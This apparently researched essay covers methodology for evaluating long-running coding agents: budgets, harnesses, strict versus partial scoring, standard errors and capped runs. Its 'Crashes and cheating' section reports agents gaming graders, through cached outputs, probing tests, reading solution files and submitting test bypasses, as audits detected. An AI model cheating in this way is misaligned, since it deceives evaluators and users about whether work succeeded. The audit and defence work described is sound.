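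Picking the best attempt is reasonable when the user could do it too. HumanEval's problems come with example tests, so retrying until the code passes them is fair. On tasks such as making a program faster, a user can time every version and keep the fastest. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks of this general kind, scored from 0 to 1. The gap between the strongest and weakest model was 0.237 in average score but only 0.122 when the best of each model's three runs counted. Weaker models sometimes found good solutions, but less consistently. Reporting only the best runs would hide much of the gap, as well as the compute used by the other two.

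### Long runs, short runs and parallel agents

A long run normally ends with one submission that the user can use directly, while ten short runs produce ten submissions, from which the user has to choose one. A fair comparison would therefore compare the long run's solve rate with the success rate of the short-run submission the user would select. Pass@10 overstates the short runs' performance unless the user always selects a correct submission when there is one.

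Using the same number of tokens also does not mean doing the same amount of work, because agents reread earlier context as they go. If every step rereads the full context and adds the same number of tokens to it, one run of 1,000 steps reads about ten times as many tokens as ten runs of 100 steps combined. The tokens used by one long run would be enough for about a hundred short ones, or 10,000 steps. Compaction reduces this difference, and prompt caching reduces the difference in dollar cost. However, each short run starts without what the agent learned in earlier runs, unless the harness carries files or notes forward.

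An agent can also divide a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with and without sub-agents on 354 tasks, under the same time limits. Using sub-agents raised token use by a factor of 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the agent, and usually made runs slower. In one Kimi Code run, the main agent gave work to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. The whole task had a 40-minute limit, so the main agent ran out of time before it could assemble the program.

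Sub-agents helped most on LoopsBench, the benchmark with the longest tasks. Claude Code solved six of the 28 sampled LoopsBench tasks with sub-agents and two without. On SWE-bench Verified, however, sub-agents lowered its solve rate from 83% to 59%. Runs with and without sub-agents had the same time limit but used different numbers of tokens. Codex solved seven LoopsBench tasks with sub-agents, one more than without, but used 51.7 million tokens per task instead of 11.5 million. That is enough for four attempts at every task without sub-agents, so the extra success is not evidence that dividing the work was a better use of the tokens.

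### Whole frontiers or ample budgets

Evaluators disagree about whether to report performance across a range of costs or to find the most that a system can do. The first approach plots accuracy against cost and identifies the frontier, meaning the systems that no other system beats on both. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that evaluations should control for cost even when money is no concern, because developers can raise accuracy simply by retrying. The accuracy of AlphaCode, an early code-writing system, rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million. On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone, a complicated new agent may seem better designed when it has only called the model more times.

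They also recommend different measures for buyers and researchers. Buyers should see the cost in dollars, along with token counts so they can recalculate it when prices change. Researchers making scientific comparisons between models should control for compute rather than dollars, because prices change and large companies may have lower costs.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard applies the frontier approach to nine models and nine benchmarks, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, so a buyer could reasonably choose either.

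A frontier includes only the systems that were tested, at the budgets the evaluators allowed. The leaderboard has no result for Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because the runs would have cost an estimated $20,000. Larger budgets could also change the ranking of the systems that were tested.

The second approach gives every system an ample budget and its best harness. Epoch AI sets ample budgets on the MirrorCode leaderboard, allowing up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. A run cut off at $10 doesn't show an evaluator whether a model can rebuild a whole program. Expensive runs can also show early what will become affordable if prices fall as o3's did.

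But there is no clear point at which a budget becomes ample, since more retries may keep raising the score. Finding the best harness also takes work, and developers may do more of it for their own models. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined the launch announcements of four models from September 2026. Their comparison tables combined the companies' own test results with competitors' scores from other announcements and public leaderboards. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Marie concludes that differences this large are unlikely to reflect the model alone, and may also come from the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring.

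The two approaches conflict less if evaluators log spending throughout a run, because they can often use the log of an expensive run to get results for smaller budgets too. When money allows, it is better to test with a large budget and publish the whole curve of score against budget.

### Shared and native harnesses

A shared harness gives every model the same tools and instructions. A native harness is built by the model's developer, such as Claude Code for Claude models or Codex for OpenAI's. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard began with shared harnesses because most models had never been compared under the same conditions. Its team reconsidered after a test on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. The team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives the scores, and the leaderboard's *Claude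 Code* page gives the costs.

| Model | Score with the shared harness | Score with Claude Code | Cost with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | $87 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | $68 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | $66 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | $332 |

Opus 4.1 ranked first with the shared harness but last with Claude Code, where Opus 4.5 ranked first. After the team corrected grading errors, Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code rose to 95%. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* notes that its costs don't account for caching, so the actual bills were probably lower.

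METR (2026) found no such advantage for native harnesses when it measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code beat Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a very simple harness, in 50.7% of samples. GPT-5 in Codex beat GPT-5 in METR's own harness in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

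A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain METR's result. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run, and raising the limit to 32 million barely changed its time horizon in Claude Code. METR suggests that Claude Code and Codex suit work in which a person checks in often. The runs had no user, but GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended one by offering to do more if the user wanted.

Opus 4.5 was in both tests, so the CORE-Bench result can't mean that Claude Code always improves the model's performance. The leaderboard team says Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models for Claude Code, or the shared harness may contain detailed instructions that helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR's result fits the second explanation better, since a model tuned for Claude Code should also have done better with it on METR's tasks. This evidence is limited because the two tests used different tasks.

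The comparison by Li, Yang and colleagues also suggests that how well a harness fits the model matters more than who built it. They tested Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in each model's native harness and in OpenCode, an open-source harness for any model. The models ranked in the same order in all three setups. Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in its native harness than in Claude Code, and 0.046 higher in OpenCode. Most of Kimi's gain therefore came from no longer using a harness built for another company's models. Using Claude Code as the shared harness gave Opus a small advantage.

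A shared harness works well for measuring how a change to a model affects its performance under fixed conditions. But a model can score far below its ability in a harness that doesn't suit it, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should try at least two. Either way, a leaderboard should name the harness and effort setting. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* names both for a benchmark with 196 checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code each fully solve 14.29% of them, but Sol costs $3.84 per checkpoint and Opus costs $0.99. Sol ran at a very high effort setting and Opus at medium, so this is a comparison of two complete set-ups, and we can't tell from it whether Sol could have matched its score for less money.

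### Comparing agents with people

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine learning research-engineering tasks. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The models are now long out of date, but the reversal shows that a claim to match human experts needs to include a time budget. The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, so the result is little evidence of what either side could have done in a single 32-hour attempt.

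Matching an agent and a person on hours is awkward because their hours cost very different amounts. The alternative is to compare what each costs to produce the same result. Opus 4.7 rebuilt the bioinformatics toolkit gotree in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks. If the engineer works 40 hours a week at $100 an hour, that is 80 to 680 hours and $8,000 to $68,000, or about 32 to 271 times the agent's cost.

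Epoch AI estimated the human time in this ratio without timing an engineer on gotree, and its high estimate is more than eight times its low one. The hourly cost is also an assumption, and doubling it would double the ratio.

The agent's cost comes from one run, which failed only one test. If only one run in three did as well and all runs cost the same, each success would cost $753. If Opus 4.7 had memorized part of gotree, an unfamiliar program would probably cost more.

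The task left out much of what engineers do. On a new project, with no finished program to copy, someone has to decide what the program should do, settle disagreements and write the tests. The project's cost should include their time, whether a person or an agent writes the code.

Code that passes its tests may still need repair. METR (2025) reviewed 15 code changes written by agents and found that none were ready to merge. It estimated that they needed an average of 42 minutes of human work, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. Those changes were far smaller than gotree. If an engineer reviewed gotree's 16,000 lines at 400 lines an hour, the review would take 40 hours and cost $4,000. The agent's version would then cost $4,251, and the ratio would fall to between 2 and 16 even if nothing needed fixing. A careful team would also review a human's code, which would raise the ratio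 again.

An engineer working without AI is also an unrealistic alternative in 2026, when many engineers use AI every day. The fair comparison for a buyer is with an engineer who has AI tools, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't cover. Some programs that an agent builds cheaply would also not have been worth paying an engineer to build. In a study of contributors to OpenAI's Codex project, Epoch AI treats estimates of unassisted human hours as only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

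## What a solve rate means when runs are long and few

A solve rate is the share of runs or tasks that meet a benchmark's standard for success. To calculate it, evaluators have to decide how much of the work must be correct, whether to average over runs or tasks, and how to count runs that time out, crash or cheat. These decisions affect the cost per solve as well as the solve rate. On a benchmark with 20 tasks, each task is worth five percentage points, so a decision that affects only two or three tasks can change the ranking.

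*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports two very different solve rates from the same runs. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 programming requests. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. For each request, the agent has two to four hours and starts from the code it has written so far. A run succeeds only if the agent passes every request. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of nine models, succeeded in 18.5% of its runs but solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. That is about 51 successful runs spread over 22 tasks, so even on the tasks it solved at least once, it succeeded in only 58% of its runs.

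The 18.5% is pass@1, the expected result of a single attempt, and the 31.9% is pass@4. Some benchmarks use a stricter measure, which *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) writes as Pass^3, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all three of its runs. This measure suits a buyer who needs the same kind of job done reliably every week. Opus 5.5 had 51 successes over 22 of the 69 tasks, so it solved at most nine tasks in all four runs. Ten would have required at least 52 successes, four on each of those ten tasks and one on each of the other 12. Its Pass^4 is therefore at most 13%.

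Averaging over runs and averaging over tasks give the same solve rate if every task has the same number of runs, but the two can differ when crashed runs are excluded. Suppose an agent passes all five runs of one task and fails two runs of another, whose other three runs crashed. The solve rate is 71% over the seven remaining runs and 50% over the two tasks. Averaging over tasks is usually better, because a task whose runs often crash still counts as much as any other.

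### One failed test in 2,001

MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one that covers an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI calls these versions near-perfect and acknowledges that they do not strictly solve the task, but on the same page it describes Opus 4.7 as having solved gotree for $251. Under the strict standard, $251 is the cost of a failed run, and gotree has no cost per solve yet.

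A slightly lower threshold would make MirrorCode look much closer to solved. According to the developers' figures, at least one model has rebuilt 68% of the programs at a threshold of 100%, and 84% at 99%.

A perfect score is also harder to reach on a program with more tests. If a program had a 99.95% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass a suite of 200 tests 90% of the time, but a suite of 2,001 tests only 37% of the time. One bug often breaks many tests at once, so the real effect is smaller. But MirrorCode's programs have from hundreds to thousands of tests, so the 100% threshold is stricter for some than for others.

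The test that gotree failed was fair, because the agent could have discovered the correct output by trying that command in the original program. Most biologists might never notice the failure, but one who works with dated evolutionary trees could get wrong results without warning.

### Strict scoring and partial credit

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested nine models on 17 web products modelled on widely used software. Agents built the products through 241 feature requests in total. Another agent tested each finished product in a browser, using 544 test plans across all the products, and a build passed only if it passed all of its plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. No open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) delivered a fully working product.

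A model can pass 98% of plans but complete only 65% of builds because each product has an average of 32 plans. If a model passed each plan 98% of the time and its failures were spread at random, it would complete about 52% of builds. If the 98% and 65% figures belong to the same model, its failures were probably concentrated in certain builds, because it completed more than 52%.

The case for strict scoring is that the person who ordered the product needs all of it to work. An online shop that passes 31 of 32 plans may still be unable to take payments, and someone then has to find and fix the fault. Replit, which made ViBench 2.0, sells a service that builds software for people who don't write code, many of whom could not fix the fault themselves. Partial credit can also reward programs of little use. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, one agent's version of seqtk, a tool for processing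 biological sequences, passed 92 of 440 tests although the agent never wrote the command for transforming sequences.

Strict scores fall quickly as tasks get longer, which makes them hard to interpret alone. The chains in Multi-step SWE average about eight requests. An agent with an 82% chance of passing each request independently would complete an average chain 19% of the time, close to Opus 5.5's actual rate. If its chance per request rose to 90%, it would complete 42%. So an agent with a low strict score may still have done most of the work correctly, and a modest improvement per request can more than double its score.

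Strict scores may also fail to separate systems when the tasks are very hard for them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 tasks that professional engineers wrote for the benchmark. Four models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit, the same four scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

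Vrdoljak and colleagues limit the credit for work that a project's maintainer would reject. Each task has a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. The task's author can mark some criteria as blockers, and a run that fails one cannot score above a set maximum. If the maximum is 0.60, for example, a run that earns 0.85 on the criteria but fails a blocker scores 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have gates, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing a gate reduces the score to zero. The weights are still the author's judgment, so a score of 40% does not mean that 40% of the work is done.

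Strict scoring depends on faultless tests and grading, because one mistake can fail a correct solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Its team audited the tasks first, then audited the failures of capable agents. The second audit found 39 faulty tasks that the first had missed, because some faults appear only when an agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

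In the first version of *ViBench*, the automatic grader agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. But if the grader wrongly failed 1% of steps, a flawless product with 32 steps would fail more than a quarter of the time when every step must pass. Catasta reports that the team validated ViBench 2.0's grading protocol to keep this strict score reliable.

For whole programs and products, the strict rate is the better headline figure because it is closest to what a user needs. Also publishing the share of tests passed takes little extra work and lets readers distinguish a near miss like gotree from a program that barely runs.

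### The standard error of 100 runs

Suppose a system passes 26 of 100 runs on a benchmark with SWE-Marathon's design of 20 tasks and five runs each. The standard error measures how far such a result typically lies from the rate that unlimited testing would give. With N tasks, K runs per task and a solve rate of p, it is

standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/(NK) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) ],

where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. If all 100 runs are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard error is 4.4 points. If runs on the same task always agree, ρ is 1 and it is 9.8 points, because the four repeats add no information and the evaluator has in effect tested 20 tasks once.

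Desai and colleagues use the formula for independent runs in SWE-Marathon's error bars. Real runs of the same task fall between independence and complete agreement. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) measured the agreement for a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each, in two sessions of 512 runs. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on only 35. It succeeded in 103 runs in one session and 97 in the other.

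The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Estimating how much the score would change if the agent repeated the same tasks requires only the variation within tasks. For one session of the small coding agent, this gives a standard error of 1.01 points, compared with 1.75 from the formula for independent runs. Estimating how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind also requires the variation between tasks. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the total variance, so ρ was about 0.66, and the formula that uses ρ gives 3.0 points.

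If SWE-Marathon runs agreed to the same degree, a 26% score would have a standard error of 2.6 points for a repeat on the same 20 tasks and 8.4 points for similar new tasks. The formula for independent runs gives 4.4 points, which would be too large for the repeat and much too small for new tasks. For similar new tasks, an approximate 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the score, would run from 9% to 43%. These figures are only a guide because ρ comes from a different agent and shorter tasks.

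Evaluators can avoid confusion by stating which uncertainty they mean. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) gives an interval for repeating its fixed set of tasks and labels it as such. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) treats the tasks as the main source of variation. It uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of the tested tasks, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the score each time. The result is very rough with only four tasks, but the method does not treat three runs of one task as three separate tasks.

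Each model's 90 runs on the MirrorCode leaderboard cover only 15 programs. Epoch AI reports the average rate of perfect solves across programs, with a standard error. It makes sense to treat the program as the unit because the Go and Ada versions of a program have to reproduce the same behaviour, and an agent that finds one difficult will often struggle with the other. For a model that solves half its runs, the standard error would be 5.3 points if all 90 were independent and 12.9 if the six runs of each program always had the same result. A reader who treats the 90 runs as separate tests could therefore mistake chance variation for a clear difference between models.

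Comparisons between two systems are usually more certain than their separate error bars suggest, because both attempt the same tasks and a hard task lowers both scores. Detecting a small gap still takes many tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Claude Opus 5.5, at 67.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, at 63.7%, although each had about 500 runs on 100 tasks.

### Why more tasks usually help more than more runs

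The table applies the formula to a 26% solve rate, with ρ at 0.66, to predict performance on similar new tasks.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 8.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 8.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.4 points |

Ten times as many runs on the same 20 tasks would hardly reduce the error, while spreading the original 100 runs over 100 tasks would almost halve it. Repeats added almost nothing in one extreme case, *cua-speedrun* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit scores were identical across five runs on 48 of 50 short computer-use tasks. Long coding runs vary more, so a few repeats are still worthwhile. Opus 5.5, for example, succeeded 58% of the time on the chains it could solve. Desai and colleagues warn that one or two runs per task are too few to distinguish small differences between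 systems.

New tasks also have to be difficult enough. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* makes this point about METR's estimates of time horizons, the task lengths at which models' success rates drop to half. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 82 take a person less than four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of those, so they provide almost no information about its time horizon. The estimates remain uncertain because the suite has few long tasks, and the essay proposes adding more.

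Long tasks are the most expensive to add. Someone has to write the specification, the hidden tests and a reference solution, then pay for pilot runs to find faults. Thirty-nine engineers helped write tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE, and the 100 tasks that passed review and selection came from 17 of them. Another run of an existing task needs only compute, which is probably why evaluators often add runs instead.

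LoopsBench can cost about $100 for each of its 112 tasks, so *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* used a random quarter of each long-horizon benchmark, with the original mix of easy, medium and hard tasks, and ran each task once per setting. The runs still cost $20,780 in total.

On a sample of only 28 LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code with sub-agents solved every task it solved without them, plus four more, a gain of 14.3 points. If sub-agents made no difference, each of those four tasks would have been equally likely to be solved only with them or only without them. There would then be a one-in-eight chance of the same setup solving all four, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

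### Runs that end at the cap

A run that the harness stops at its cap is censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats such a run as evidence only that the agent needed longer than the cap allowed, not that it couldn't do the task.

In the ProgramBench results from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, no agent fully solved any of the 50 sampled tasks, but the agents seem to have failed for different reasons. Claude Code and Kimi Code worked for an average of 39 to 40 minutes. One Kimi Code run had a 40-minute limit, and if the other runs did too, most of these two agents' runs probably ended because they ran out of time. Codex worked for an average of 23 to 25 minutes, so it must usually have stopped by itself, which suggests that it could not tell when a program was incomplete. Codex also passed more than half of the tests on average, while the others passed less than 2%.

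A stopped run can be treated as unfinished, rather than failed, only if the decision to stop it did not depend on how it was going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs that reach a fixed step limit as unfinished for this reason. It counts a run as a failure if it ended because the agent wrote output that the harness could not execute, since the agent caused the run to end. An evaluator who saves money by stopping runs that look hopeless should report them separately, because they were less likely to succeed than other unfinished runs.

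A solve rate should count unfinished runs in the total. Suppose that 30 of 100 runs pass, 30 submit failing work and 40 run out of budget before finishing. The solve rate within that budget is 30%. Dropping the 40 unfinished runs would raise it to 50% and reward an agent that finishes only easy tasks.

*CheckerBench* (2026) follows this rule. It recalculates the results of seven models at cutoffs from 10 to 50 minutes, counting unfinished runs as failures and keeping all 300 tasks in every calculation. It counts only the time the agent was active, excluding queues and maintenance pauses, so a busy server affected the results less.

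A report can use the same approach for spending. The table below gives an example for 60 hypothetical runs with a $500 cap.

| Spend per run | Solved | Submitted failing work | Still running | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3 | 2 | 55 | 5% |
| $50 | 12 | 6 | 42 | 20% |
| $200 | 21 | 12 | 27 | 35% |
| $500 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 40% |

The solve rate alone suggests that progress had nearly stopped by $500. The column of runs still going shows that 18 of the 60 were unfinished at that point, so the rate with no cap could be as high as 70%. Only three of the 27 runs still going at $200 had succeeded by $500, so a somewhat higher cap would probably have added few solves, though nobody can be sure without resuming the 18 unfinished runs.

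When few runs reach the time limit, a longer limit can't change the solve rate much. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a study of agents that build computer models of living tissue, limited every run to four hours. Only 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol reached the limit, and none of 375 with GPT-6 Luna did. More time could have changed the outcome of fewer than 2% of the Sol runs.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring work that exists when time runs out. In *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks, a run that exceeds its limit counts as a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission file. The same run could count as a success under SWE-agent's rule, which is to submit whatever exists at the cap, so solve rates under the two rules are not directly comparable.

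### Crashes and cheating

A server failure is not evidence about the agent. The Morpheus.AI team restarted runs that failed because of the infrastructure, with an empty workspace and the full budget, but did not repeat runs in which the agent timed out or produced an invalid file. Some crashes are harder to classify because the agent can cause them, for example by filling the disk or shutting down a server it needs. Evaluators should decide which failures justify a restart before they see the results, or they may excuse more failures by the system they expect to win. They should also publish the number of runs affected. Vrdoljak and colleagues report 3,495 scored runs out of a possible 3,500, so the five missing runs can hardly have influenced their results.

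Cheating is a larger problem on long tasks, since an agent with hours and full access to a computer can look for weaknesses in the grading. Zeng and colleagues tested their own graders by attacking them. In one attack on a task about speeding up encryption code, the program stored its earlier outputs and returned them when the same inputs came back. The graders measured it as 194 times faster than the original, while the reference solution was 38 times faster. The graders now change the inputs on every timed call.

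In Desai and colleagues' audit of SWE-Marathon, an AI judge gave each run a suspicion score for cheating, from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had taken some step towards cheating, such as probing the tests or reading a solution file. A score of at least 0.85 meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass of the tests. Agents attempted to cheat in 13.8% of runs. They submitted a bypass in 132 runs (10.2%), none of which passed.

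GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. No configuration in SWE-Marathon passed more than 30% of its runs, so if GPT-5.5's bypasses had worked, cheating alone could have put it near the top of the ranking. The bypasses failed, and GPT-5.5 might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so its solve rate may understate its ability.

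These percentages are lower bounds, because the audit can find only cheating that leaves a trace in the log or triggers one of the benchmark's defences. An agent that tailored its program to the visible tests without writing about it could go unnoticed, and if its work passed, the run would count as an honest success. The finding that no cheating run was rewarded therefore applies only to cheating the audit detected.

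Epoch AI tested MirrorCode more directly by instructing agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current harness. This is useful evidence about the defences, but a more capable model might find a way to cheat that earlier ones missed. Evaluators should publish the cheating figures beside the solve rate, as well as subtracting the cheating runs from it, because both cheating attempts and defences change over time.

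### What a fair report states

- The threshold for a solve, and the share of tests passed as well as the strict solve rate.
- The number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and the results for each task.
- Whether the score is an average over runs or tasks, and whether it is for one attempt or the best of several.
- The standard error, how the evaluators calculated it, and whether it applies to repeats of the same tasks or to similar new ones.
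- The cap, whether the agents knew it, and how many runs reached it.
- The solve rate at several levels of spending, with the number of runs still going at each and token counts from which readers can recompute the cost.
- How many runs crashed, and which of them the evaluators repeated or left out.
- How many runs attempted to cheat, how many submitted a bypass, and how many of those passed.

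## Two similar benchmarks with opposite results

In spring 2026, two benchmarks tested agents on rebuilding command-line programs from their behaviour and documentation. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 56% of the tasks in MirrorCode and none of those in ProgramBench. One of its MirrorCode runs cost $251, while its ProgramBench runs cost $3.81 on average. The evidence suggests that this difference in budget explains at most part of the gap in results.

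### ProgramBench's tasks and limits

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) contains 200 tasks based on open-source projects. They range from cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters, to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code. An agent gets the compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the usage documentation, but has no internet access. It chooses the programming language and the design, and submits source code with a script that compiles it.

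Another agent, which could read the source code, wrote about 80% of the tests by running the original program and recording what it did. The rest came from the projects' own test suites. The team discarded any test that the original program did not pass consistently and any that a dummy program passed. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. The agent doing the task never sees the tests, and it solves the task only if its program passes all of them.

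Nine models attempted each task once in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 1,000 steps and six hours but no cost limit. None of the models solved any task. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Model calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.2% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
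| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| GPT 5.4 | 38.3% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |

The strict threshold explains little of the gap between the benchmarks. If passing 95% of the tests were enough, Opus 4.7 would still have solved only 3% of ProgramBench tasks. Failed attempts at MirrorCode typically passed at least 90% of the tests, while Opus 4.7 passed about half on an average ProgramBench task.

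### What voluntary stopping shows

Agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Yang and colleagues say this suggests that the limits "do not artificially constrain model performance". That is correct for Opus 4.7 in a narrow sense, because none of its 200 runs reached either limit. With the same harness and instructions, higher limits would almost certainly have left its score at zero.

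The pooled figure combines models that differ. Opus 4.6 reached the six-hour limit on 29 of its 200 tasks, or about one in seven. Even if all 29 runs had eventually succeeded, it would have solved only 14.5% of the benchmark. The harness also warns an agent to wrap up when fewer than 20 steps or ten minutes remain. If the agent then submits, the run counts as voluntary even though the limit prompted it. Few of Opus 4.7's runs can have received the step warning, since they averaged only 93 calls.

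But an agent that stops early may still have a lot to gain from more work. It decides when to submit based on its instructions and what it can check. A ProgramBench agent has to create its own inputs, run both programs and compare the results. Fifty matching comparisons may not reveal that a whole command is missing. A MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests, see which ones fail and keep going.

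ProgramBench's limits made no difference to Opus 4.7 in that benchmark, but with that feedback, a six-hour limit could start to matter. In MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 worked for 14 hours on its near-perfect version of the bioinformatics toolkit gotree, so ProgramBench's time limit would have ended that run before it was halfway through.

Yang and colleagues also found that longer runs scored only slightly better. The share of tests passed had a correlation of 0.27 with the number of model calls and 0.21 with cost. These figures pool all the models and tasks, and agents may work longer on harder programs, which would hide some of the benefit of extra work. A more direct test would be to reopen the submitted runs, tell the agents to look for remaining differences from the original program, and count how many more tasks they solve.

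### The same models in other harnesses

Later studies kept the model and the ProgramBench tasks fixed and changed the harness. *Thinking Before Thinking* compared two controllers that directed the same coding agents, with up to 1,200 model calls per task. The simpler controller chose each action in a single call. With GPT-5.5, it used about 18% of its allowed calls, and its score stayed near 64% of tests passed with a limit of either 400 or 1,200 calls. The other controller regularly reviewed progress, listed possible next steps and weighed them against the remaining budget. It used most of its calls, and its score rose from 64.1% with a limit of 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200.

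So the harness affected how much of the budget GPT-5.5 used, and a bigger budget helped only in the harness that used it. With Opus 4.8, the simpler controller roughly doubled its calls from 376 to 768 when given a larger budget, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The reviewing controller scored 56.6% with 400 calls and 67.2% with 1,200. Scores depended on how the harness directed the extra work as well as on how much work the agent did.

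*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness called Program-Agent, which prevents an agent from finishing too early. In one session, the agent studies the original program and writes down how it behaves. In a second session it writes the new program, and in a third it compares the two and lists the differences. The writing and comparing then repeat for a fixed number of rounds. A small Qwen model that the team had trained on similar tasks passed 43.5% of tests with one round, 54.1% with three and 56.3% with five.

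*HarnessPro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used agents to study the logs of earlier runs and rewrite the harness. On 100 ProgramBench tasks, the best version raised GPT-5.5's score by 9.3 points and its average cost from $2.65 to $2.95. Another version beat the original harness for less money, scoring 64.3% for $2.18.

| Model | Original harness | Tests passed | New harness | Tests passed | Source |
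|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 58.0% | Reviewing controller | 71.5% | *Thinking Before Thinking* |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 60.3% | HarnessPro | 69.6% | Pan and colleagues |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 65.5% | Reviewing controller | 67.2% | *Thinking Before Thinking* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 34.9% | Program-Agent | 55.7% | Yang, Bao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Code | 57.7% | Program-Agent | 59.0% | Yang, Bao and colleagues |

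The harness made a large difference to the share of tests passed for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, but a small one for DeepSeek and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is the closest model in these studies to Opus 4.7, which scored 0% and 56% on the two benchmarks. Of the three studies, only the one on Program-Agent also reports full solves. Qwen solved one of 200 tasks in each harness, and DeepSeek solved none in either. A better harness would probably have raised Opus 4.7's share of tests passed on ProgramBench, but these studies give no evidence that it would have brought the solve rate close to 56%.

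### The two designs side by side

The table compares ProgramBench with the version of MirrorCode that produced the 56% result. The last column shows which benchmark's score each difference should raise.

| Feature | ProgramBench | MirrorCode | Should score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds | MirrorCode |
| Tool that runs the visible tests | No | Yes, without limit | MirrorCode |
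| Programming language | Agent's choice | Set by the task | ProgramBench |
| Program size | 212 to 2.7 million lines | Small utilities to more than 60,000 lines | MirrorCode |
| Tests per program | 224 to 14,645 | Hundreds to thousands | Little difference |
| Harness | mini-SWE-agent, with a command line only | Command line, file editor and compaction | MirrorCode |
| Limits | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | MirrorCode |
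| Opus 4.7's spend | $3.81 on average | $251 on gotree | MirrorCode, if the extra work is useful |

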